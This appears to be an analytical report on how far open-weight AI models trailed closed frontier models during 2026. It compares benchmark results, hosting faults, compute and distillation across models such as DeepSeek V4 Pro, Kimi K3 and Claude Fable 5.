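The best evidence comes from DeepSeek V4. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the larger version, V4 Pro, and published its results a week after the release. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were around two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

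| Test | Held out from developers? | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | No | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | No | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research-level science) | No | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | Yes | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly | 46% | 63% | 79% |

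V4 Pro was within five points of Opus 4.6 on the three published tests and 16 or 17 points behind on the other two. DeepSeek tuning the model to published tests could explain this pattern. But private tests also tend to differ in content. ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML use deliberately unfamiliar problems, and open models may be worse at those. *How far behind are open models?* can't separate the two explanations, because its "reasoning" category has the longest lag and all three tests in that category are private. The distinction hardly matters to a user, since under either explanation the public scores overstate how well the model will do on new kinds of task.

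Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three of CAISI's nine tests produce most of the gap: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2, and a set of hacking challenges that CAISI ran only in part for V4, estimating the rest statistically. The weighting gives their objection some support, because these three tests carry half the total weight. CAISI weights five subject areas equally. ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges are each the only test in their area, and PortBench makes up half of the software area.

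However, CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. V4 Pro also scored 90% or more on four of the six remaining tests, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher. The eight-month estimate may be too high, but dropping the three tests would not give a more trustworthy one.

### Faulty hosting

An open model can also score badly because the company hosting it has made a mistake. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested the same open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. GLM-4.6, a Z.ai model from September 2025, scored about 80% through some hosts and under 40% through others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts rejected requests, returned empty answers or cut long ones short. Epoch counted these failures as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do in its published results, so the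 worst scores exaggerate the usual problem. But hosts were noticeably worse at running new models than established ones, and the measured lag depends on the scores of new models.

Testers could avoid most of these faults by using the developer's own service, but those who run private tests are reluctant to send their questions to a company that could train on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete, explains that before testing an open model, METR must find a host that runs it correctly and stores no data. WeirdML and FrontierMath take the same precaution. Hosting faults therefore make the lag look longer mostly on private tests.

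Moonshot AI noticed the problem after it released K2 Thinking, when users kept reporting odd scores. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of these scores to wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. With K2.6, it published a set of checks that includes a mathematics test with very long answers, because short tests miss some faults, and a test of tool use, because small errors add up over a long task.

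In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared commercial hosts with its own reference installation of the official weights. The most restrictive hosts of GLM-5.2 cut off the model's reasoning and scored at most half as high as the reference on a sample of Humanity's Last Exam. Most hosts of V4 Pro, however, matched the reference.

Hosting can't explain the whole difference between public and private tests. CAISI installed V4 Pro itself on cloud hardware, reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score, and still measured an eight-month lag. The matching score on science questions makes a serious fault in the setup unlikely, though it doesn't prove that every long agent task ran properly.

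Even with a correct installation, the agent software can affect the comparison. Epoch AI found that changing it shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Weaker models may generally depend more on good agent software, though two models are thin evidence for this. If they do, the plain set-ups that CAISI and Epoch use will make the lag look slightly longer.

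### Missing models and lucky scores

The lag can look longer than it is if an open model hasn't been tested, or shorter if a closed one hasn't. Epoch had no ECI score for V4, but this probably made little difference, because K2.6 was slightly ahead of V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index at the time.

The gaps in coverage are worse on private tests. Between late November 2025 and May 2026, METR added results for eight closed models and no open ones. The last open model it had measured was Kimi K2 Thinking. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that this model's time horizon of 58 minutes was level with that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about eight months older. A model with that time horizon should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert 58 minutes. METR's results don't show whether K2.5, K2.6 or GLM-5.1 would do better.

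V4 also had no official score on ARC-AGI-2. The same reader asked how a score of about 40% would change the results. That score would match closed models from November 2025, a lag of about five months, and perhaps some from the summer, a lag of eight or nine. The WeirdML team agreed and added that they had expected V4 to shorten the gap more than it had so far. A few missing results like this could noticeably lower the private-test figure.

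The team tried to limit the effect of untested models by leaving out any threshold that one of them would probably have crossed first. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make these judgements and overruled some of them, always to keep a data point that Claude had excluded. It's hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the estimate.

Lucky first crossings tend to favour closed models, which makes the lag look longer, and the effect may not be small. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model with a true score of 80% will typically land two or three points above or below that on a single run, and the thresholds are only five points apart. Epoch runs this test 16 times per model, which removes much of the noise. METR runs each of its much longer tasks six times.

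### Closed developers' access to private tests

A developer may have seen the questions on a "private" benchmark. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. If this access helped its models, they crossed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag measured on FrontierMath is too long.

ARC-AGI-2 has a milder version of the problem. The ARC Prize Foundation reports leading scores only on its semi-private and private question sets, to reduce the risk that models have trained on the answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes only the fully private set as free from leaks in theory, and the scores in *How far behind are open models?* come from the semi-private set. To test a closed model, the foundation has to send these puzzles to the developer's servers, but to test an open model it usually sends them to an unrelated host. Any leak would help closed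 models more and lengthen the measured lag.

Nobody has shown that a developer trained on either set. WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's tasks don't have these particular problems, and the study rates them as the most cleanly run of its private tests.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the spring models

An overall lag can hide large differences between skills. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gave V4 Pro 52 points on the company's index, up from 42 for its predecessor, V3.2. V4 Pro led all open models on a test of realistic office work, with a rating of 1,554, compared with 1,535 for GLM-5.1 and 1,484 for K2.6. But when it failed to answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 94% of the time. It handled only text, and its reasoning was so long that running the index cost $1,071, more than for K2.6 but less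 than a quarter of the cost for Claude Opus 4.7.

K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro led the open models that April with 54 points. On the hardest tests, all three models trailed the frontier by much more than they did in total score. Artificial Analysis reports that they scored 4% to 12% on research-level physics problems, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5, and 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5.

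The ranking of the open models was also unstable. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*, which uses a later version of the index, gives V4 Pro a score of 45. K2.6 scored 43 in June under nearly the same version.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, too late to be included in Epoch's estimate. The website AlphaNeural reproduces a table of results, apparently Z.ai's own, in which GLM-5.2 scores 20.9% on the same physics test. GLM-5.1 had scored 4.6% ten weeks earlier. If the new figure is accurate, even a large gap on a hard test can narrow quickly.

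### How far behind in coding?

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, thought open models were 8 to 12 months behind in coding, while the technology writer Ramez Naam thought they were about four months behind. The two studies disagreed in much the same way about general ability.

Mollick had already argued in March that Chinese open models were fragile on unfamiliar tasks. According to Blockchain News, he based this on ARC-AGI-2 scores of 12% for Kimi K2.5, 5% for GLM-5 and 4% for DeepSeek V3.2, all below the leading closed models of July 2025. These scores were soon out of date, since V4 Pro scored 46% in CAISI's test less than two months later. The benchmark also consists of puzzles, so it provides little direct evidence about coding.

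Naam's figure fits results on short programming jobs. On Code Arena, people compare two web pages or small apps without knowing which model built each one. In late April, Claude Opus 4.7 led with a rating of 1,565, compared with 1,534 for GLM-5.1 and 1,529 for K2.6, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. By the standard Elo formula, people would prefer Opus 4.7's work to GLM-5.1's only about 54% of the time. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a vendor's analysis of 18 Artificial Analysis measures, finds that the coding lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while the average across all 18 stayed just under five months.

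Lambert argued in Interconnects that coding was the one field where open models should stay close to the frontier, because developers can train on large amounts of public code and check the results automatically.

Results on longer programming tasks support Mollick. V4 Pro was 34 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the leading open models scored 43% to 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%. So a lag of four months is plausible for making a web page, but eight or more is plausible for having an agent take over a large piece of software.

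Lambert reports a similar difference when using the models. An agent works from its context, the text available to it, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier steps. As the context grows, open models become unreliable sooner than Claude or OpenAI's Codex, so Lambert has to clear it and start again more often. Still, Lambert doesn't regard open models as a different class of tool, and thinks they are much closer to the closed models than many people expected.

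Lambert's colleague Florian Brand thinks the true gap is smaller still. In their joint newsletter, they agree that the benchmarks are flawed, but Lambert thinks the gap is larger than Brand does. Brand says simple test set-ups can hide what models can do. For example, benchmarks suggested that AI couldn't yet move a whole application to another programming language, but Bun, a large software project, had already moved from Zig to Rust with a million changed lines.

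### Which figure to use

A lag of four to six months is a reasonable estimate for someone who mainly wants answers to science and maths questions or help with short programs, because the public tests contain similar work. For unfamiliar problems or long agent tasks, eight to ten months is a better assumption. The WeirdML team suspects that the lag in real work is even longer, because closed developers have more business customers and get more feedback from them, but the team calls this speculation.

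The lag in general ability seems best estimated at six to eight months. Estimates from public tests are too short because models train on published questions. Hosting faults, leaks and scores that cross a threshold by luck make estimates from private tests too long. Epoch's stricter rule gives six months and CAISI's tests give eight, although CAISI tested only one of the leading open models.

These figures all measure past lags, so they don't predict how long an open model will take to match GPT-5.5. If the lag is growing, as *How far behind are open models?* finds, the wait will be longer than any of those measured so far.

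Someone with a fixed set of tasks may only need a model that is good enough for them, however far it trails the frontier. One programmer who commented on the study had access to both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B, a much smaller open model, and sometimes chose Qwen. Qwen automated the boring work well but needed close supervision, which helped the programmer keep understanding the code.

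## July to December 2026: Kimi K3 and what followed

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights and a technical report on 27 July (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) or GLM-5.2 (753 billion), but it uses only 104 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

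Among K3's closed rivals, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was 49 days old on the day of the announcement, Claude Fable 5 was 37 days old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was seven days old. Moonshot published results on 35 tests. According to the analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. At face value, the lag had shrunk to about seven weeks, the age of Opus 4.8.

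### Moonshot's figures and independent ones

Moonshot ran many of these tests itself, under varying conditions. The Decoder points out that some models ran in Moonshot's own agent software, Kimi Code, and others in Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The closed models also had safety filters. On SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks, these filters diverted Fable 5 to a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. The score fairly reflects what a customer would have got, but probably not what the model can do.

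Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists more tests than the launch announcement and gives the sources of the scores. The table shows a selection. Vals AI is another company that tests models.

| Test | Who tested K3 | Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Moonshot | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | Moonshot | 81.2 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
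| SWE-Marathon (long programming tasks) | Moonshot | 42.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.0 |
| AA-Briefcase (long business projects, Elo) | Artificial Analysis | 1,548 | 1,354 | 1,495 | 1,583 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo) | Artificial Analysis | 1,686 | 1,593 | 1,736 | 1,747 |
| Finance Agent v2 | Vals AI | 54.4 | 53.9 | 53.8 | 56.3 |
| Legal Research Bench | Vals AI | 44.2 | 43.8 | 48.1 | 49.5 |

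For ten tests, Moonshot took all the scores from outside testers or public leaderboards. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on all ten of these, Sol on seven and Fable 5 on three. Those shares are close to the ones at launch, so there is no sign that Moonshot's own runs flattered K3. (One of the three wins over Fable 5 is doubtful, because the leaderboard marked 40% of Fable 5's tasks as downgraded.)

However, Moonshot chose which tests to publish. scaling01 notes that 24 of the original 35 covered vision or agent work and none was a serious test of mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

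In an independent evaluation published on 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index. K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and Sol and about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The previous best open model, GLM-5.2, had scored 51. But K3 made things up more often than its predecessor, K2.6. Of the factual questions it failed to answer correctly, K3 gave wrong answers to 51% and declined to answer the rest, compared with 39% wrong answers for K2.6.

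K3 was also expensive for an open model. An average task on the index cost $0.94 through Moonshot's service, almost as much as with Sol ($1.04) and about three times as much as with GLM-5.2 ($0.32). K3 also took about two and a half times as long per task as Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, according to Artificial Analysis.

### Seven weeks or five months

K3's lag depends heavily on the index used. Each figure below is the time between the release of the first closed model to match or beat K3's score and the release of K3's weights on 27 July.

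| Index | First closed model at K3's level | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 48 days |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Probably GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 95 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 144 days |

The 95-day figure comes from Raschka, who doesn't name the closed model, but counting back 95 days leads to the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The last row uses scaling01's own calculation of K3's ECI from the first available results, which gives 155.5 (90% interval: 153.9 to 158.2).

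scaling01 prefers the ECI, because agent tasks and short programming jobs make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 was best at those. The ECI also included FrontierMath, where K3 did badly. Both numbers are useful, but for different people. Someone who wants an agent for office work can expect something closer to the seven weeks, and a mathematician should expect a good deal more than five months.

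SemiAnalysis found K3 even closer to the frontier. Cloutier and colleagues write that it may outscore Fable 5 on their composite for the agent period, which combines Terminal-Bench, a web research test, a simulated banking service and a programming test called DeepSWE. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Fable 5 on the same or similar versions of the first three. SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it and partly because developers can train models for public tests.

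In the same analysis, open models caught up faster in this period than in earlier ones. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, whereas catching up with o1 took open models 8.5 months. But GPT-5.2, released soon after Opus 4.5, scored higher on the firm's tests, and six months passed before GLM-5.2 beat it. Measuring from Opus 4.5 therefore makes the lag appear to shrink somewhat faster.

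### Where open models led, tied and trailed

Closed developers had moved ahead again by 1 September, when four closed models led the Intelligence Index and the next four were open. Mozilla puts the best open model three points behind the leader and, in the September edition of its report, sorts the remaining differences by type of work.

Open models led in building web pages. K3 entered LMArena's Frontend Code Arena in first place, with a rating of 1,679, and led in six of its seven categories. In a similar blind vote in April, the best open model was about 30 points behind.

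Mozilla calls agent work at the command line "contested", and K3's half-point deficit to Sol on Terminal-Bench is too small to mean anything. Three of the wins that Mozilla credits to K3 are also too small to mean anything. In Moonshot's table, K3 beat the better of Sol and Fable 5 by 0.2 points on ProgramBench (writing programs), 0.1 on SpreadsheetBench 2 and 0.8 on BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web). On BrowseComp, Moonshot had K3 condense its notes when they grew long. Without this, K3 scored 90.4, the same as Sol.

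Closed models led in expert knowledge work. Mozilla reports a gap of 92 Elo points between Fable 5 and K3 on GDPval-AA v2, based on Artificial Analysis's ratings of 17 July (1,760 and 1,668). By the standard Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's about 63% of the time. As new comparisons came in, the gap fell to 61 points by 23 July, which lowers that figure to 59%. K2.6 was rated only 1,190, so open models had improved a great deal on this test since April.

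The widest gap in Mozilla's report is in retrieval from very long texts. In this test, models have to find several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. These results don't show how well K3, which also accepts a million tokens, would do. K3 scored 74.7% on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, against 73.7% for Sol and 70.0% for Fable 5, but the documents in that test are much shorter than a million tokens. Someone who wants to search a whole archive with an open model should test it on that job first.

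K3 was also weak at hard science. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 23.4%, compared with 28.6% for Fable 5 and 32.3% for Sol. The leading open models had scored 4% to 12% in April, so the gap was closing quickly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on another family of open models, reports that the family's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, approaches closed models on agent tasks and trails them mainly in expert-level scientific reasoning. Unlike K3, that model was good at admitting ignorance. It was far better than the three closed models in the comparison at avoiding invented facts, though all three recalled more facts correctly.

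The gap between open and closed models in understanding images depends heavily on the test. On Moonshot's vision tests, K3 was roughly level with the best closed models. Two months later, Epoch AI published a test using 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture, on which open models were about seven months behind. As gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) explains, the model has to work out the three-dimensional structure from a photo, compare it with the correct design and find the mistake, such as a bracket facing the wrong way.

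The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took the lead. A score of 80% on 60 photographs has a standard error of about five points. The frontier rose by about five points a month, so an error of that size would shift the lag by only about a month. The test covers only three pieces of furniture, though, so the seven-month lag may not apply to other kinds of visual reasoning.

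### Mozilla's time horizons

Mozilla published this edition on 14 September. The press article *La course aux modèles les plus puissants s'intensifie* (Baba Aissa, 2026) led with its estimate of a 4.4-month lag. Mozilla derived this figure from METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

According to Mozilla, the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. It also says that a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The calculation behind this is simple. An open model with a lag of *L* months has the horizon that closed models had *L* months ago. If the closed horizon doubles every $d_c$ months, it has since grown by a factor of

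$$2^{L/d_c} = 2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

With a doubling time of 3.9 months, a lag of 4.4 months would give a factor of 2.19. That ratio would be right if the lag measured how long open models need to reach today's closed horizon, because the ratio would then depend on how fast open models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so the corresponding open model would have a horizon of 6.9 hours by the first calculation and 5.5 hours by the second.

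Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can do jobs that take under eight hours and that neither can do jobs that take more than twelve. This division is too sharp, because a model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of 12-hour tasks and still completes some longer ones. Opus 4.6 also dates from February, so it was well behind the frontier by September.

A single lag figure is also hard to reconcile with two different doubling times, because the lag would change over time. With doubling times of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones, open models would improve as much in one month as closed models do in 1.41 months. The lag would shrink by 0.41 months every month, and open models would overtake closed ones in less than 11 months, around the summer of 2027. If the doubling times were swapped, open models would make only 0.71 months' worth of closed-model progress each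 month, and the lag would grow by about three and a half months a year.

The answer therefore depends on whether open or closed models are improving faster, and there is little evidence on that. scaling01 puts the doubling time for AI models in software engineering at about four months, which is hard to reconcile with 5.5 months for closed models. METR has tested few open models, and the last one it had measured by May was about eight months behind, nearly twice Mozilla's figure. METR's tests are also becoming less useful for this comparison. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

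### The frontier moves on

In the autumn, developers of closed models extended their lead over K3. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. By 23 October, Epoch AI scored Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place above them. K3's preliminary score was more than ten points lower, and the closed model it had matched in July was by then seven and a half months old.

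Moonshot responded with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) dates the launch to 23 October, and the weights came out on 4 November. On 1 December, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Two days later, Raschka used the Progress Index to compare both models with the closed frontier.

| Open model | Weights published | Closed model at that level | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December |
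|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | Released 23 April | 95 days | 224 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

The 224-day lag for K3 is extrapolated from Raschka's figure and shows how far behind a user who had stayed with K3 would have been. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and the best open model, K3.1 Pro, had 337. Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, so Americans who wanted a domestic open model had to accept a lag about three months longer than K3.1 Pro's.

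K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is the shortest among the releases that Raschka discusses, including Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but it describes only the day of release. K3's weights came out 95 days behind, and its successor's weights came out 100 days later. If no other open model overtook K3 in between, the lag on this index averaged 95 + 100/2 = 145 days over those 100 days, or nearly five months. For someone who always uses the best open model, this average is a better guide than either release-day figure.

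### A forecast for 3 December

Raschka's measurement happened to fall on the day for which Dborin (2026) had forecast a lag of zero. Dborin's June forecast, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. The line reached zero around 3 December.

Raschka's 93-day figure comes from a different index, so it doesn't strictly refute the forecast, but the Intelligence Index results also count against it. In late November, Artificial Analysis ranked three closed models, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, in the top three places in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The forecast had looked plausible for a few weeks in July, when K3 came within seven weeks of the frontier on that index.

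Dborin hadn't believed the headline forecast either. The title was meant to provoke, and the same article reports a flat average lag of just under five months across 18 measures. Outside coding, the lag had grown moderately on most of them. The flat average proved much more accurate than the forecast. It is about the same as the 145 days between K3 and K3.1 Pro, although the two figures come from different tests.

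scaling01's trend lines are just as sensitive to the choice of index. On the Intelligence Index, Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027, and on the ECI they would never catch up. Someone planning around an open model should probably assume that it will stay three to six months behind in general ability, and longer for some kinds of work, until an open model actually reaches the frontier.

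### What the public frontier leaves out

These measurements all start from the day a closed model is released to the public, when its developer may already have had it for months. In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI warns that its estimate probably understates the true gap whenever closed laboratories have stronger unreleased models. Raschka adds a similar caveat.

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the size of the error. Anthropic's employees had access to it from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April without a general release. Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, was about as capable. scaling01 estimates that Mythos scores 161 on the ECI and Fable 5 scores 160, and thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos, meaning it was trained on Mythos's outputs. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November. The lag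 to that date is 4.9 months from Fable 5's release, 6.9 months from Mythos's announcement and 8.3 months from the start of employee access.

These figures are rough because they combine two indices and depend on Mythos and Fable 5 being equal. Another open model may have reached that level before K3.1 Pro. Still, the release policy alone adds more than three months to the lag in this case.

In July, scaling01 predicted that Chinese models would need about 11 months from April to match Mythos, with a range of roughly nine to 14. K3.1 Pro seems to have done it in seven, though the Progress Index also rated K3 more favorably than the ECI did. scaling01's article made a better argument about closed models, suggesting that K3 appeared to have caught up because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back models such as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 for legal and safety reasons. Both had come out by late September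 and raised the frontier considerably. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they were ready in July.

Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Fable 5 was released about 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming training ended in mid-February. That is about half as long as OpenAI held back GPT-4. They argue from this comparison that longer safety testing at American companies hasn't caused the recent narrowing of the gap.

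Outsiders can rarely check what a company has in-house. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR still published its estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that speed, a three-month lag behind Anthropic's internal models is about as large a gap in ability as a six-month lag was before.

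The difference between public and internal models may soon grow. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would pause general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. OpenAI and Google can still raise the public frontier, but if they don't for a while, open models will close the measured gap even if Anthropic keeps improving its models internally.

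Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Unlike a delayed release, this leaves Anthropic without a new model to use internally in the meantime. Developers of open models therefore get some time to catch up, although Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

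## Why open models stay months behind

Developers of open models trail Anthropic and OpenAI because they have much less computing power and see less of how people use AI at work. The gap is only months because they can copy what the leaders have shown to work, which costs far less than discovering it. The measured lag also depends on which companies publish their best models, and in 2026 Meta and Alibaba both withheld flagship models.

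### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations each developer used to train its model and labels each estimate with a confidence level.

| Model | Weights | Release | Training compute (operations) | Epoch's label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
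| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

Training compute is usually estimated as six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Developers of open models often publish their parameter and token counts, but OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, don't publish them for these models. The two largest figures in the table are therefore educated guesses.

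If the guesses about compute are right, GPT-5 took 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 took 86 times as much. Yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower than K2.5, which came out six months later. K2.5 also beat GPT-4 by 22 points with just over a quarter as much compute. Over time, better methods and data can apparently substitute for a lot of compute.

A lag of seven months is shorter than the gap in compute would suggest. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, for example, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute would need about 2.2 years to catch up (3^2.2 ≈ 11). For better methods alone to shorten the lag to seven months, they would have to cut the compute needed more than sixtyfold a year, which is implausible. So either GPT-5 used much less compute than Epoch guesses, or developers of open models get help that the leader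 didn't have.

AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho. A company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas before it commits to one. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and Chinese chipmakers can't yet make up the shortfall. Chinese developers can still smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services, so the controls limit their compute without cutting it off. Epoch calls the future of the compute gap an open question, but says the gap could grow in the near term because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips each. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between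 American and Chinese AI may be widening.

But a shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had no trouble buying them and still trained gpt-oss-120b with about as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3.2. Amazon's Ergo also trails the Chinese K3.1 Pro. An American company with plenty of hardware may not want to use it on a model it gives away.

### Copying methods and hiring people

Once one company has shown that something works, its rivals know what to try. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, academics had only an outline of the design. Within seven months, a small team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and probably used about half as much compute. Reasoning models spread similarly after OpenAI released o1. Epoch reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt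 the method within two weeks of o1's announcement.

Even a developer that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. That training time alone could account for much of the lag seen in 2026.

Closed companies overtake one another faster than open models catch up with them. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. These companies don't have to start from a rival's release, because they already have their own next models in training.

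Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, but this probably helps the leading labs more than those behind them. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Published papers help everyone, since OpenAI can read DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 as easily as Moonshot can.

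### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original form, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_t \sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid c_t)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(v \mid c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the text before position *t* and *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives one word a 70% chance and another 30%, the student learns both numbers from a single example.

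A company that distils a rival's closed model usually gets only the finished text. It then trains the student to make the teacher's actual words $y_t$ more likely:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid c_t)$$

Each example now carries less information, but the method is simple and works with any model that answers questions. The teacher can also help in other ways, such as grading the student's attempts or creating tasks for reinforcement learning.

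DeepSeek's small models show how well training on a larger model's output can work. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, roughly four billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on them. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics contest, not far below R1's 79.8%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. On graduate-level science questions, the two models scored 62.1% and 33.8%, compared with 71.5% for R1. A model much smaller than the one whose output it was trained on performs much worse, and the gap varies by subject.

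Epoch AI looked for evidence that distillation saves compute across a broad range of skills and found little. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model does noticeably worse on some tests, especially of factual recall. Epoch guesses from this that distillation cuts the compute a company needs severalfold, though probably by less than tenfold. That is the kind of extra saving needed to make the arithmetic above work, but the evidence is too thin to show how much of the catch-up distillation explains.

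### The accusations of 2026

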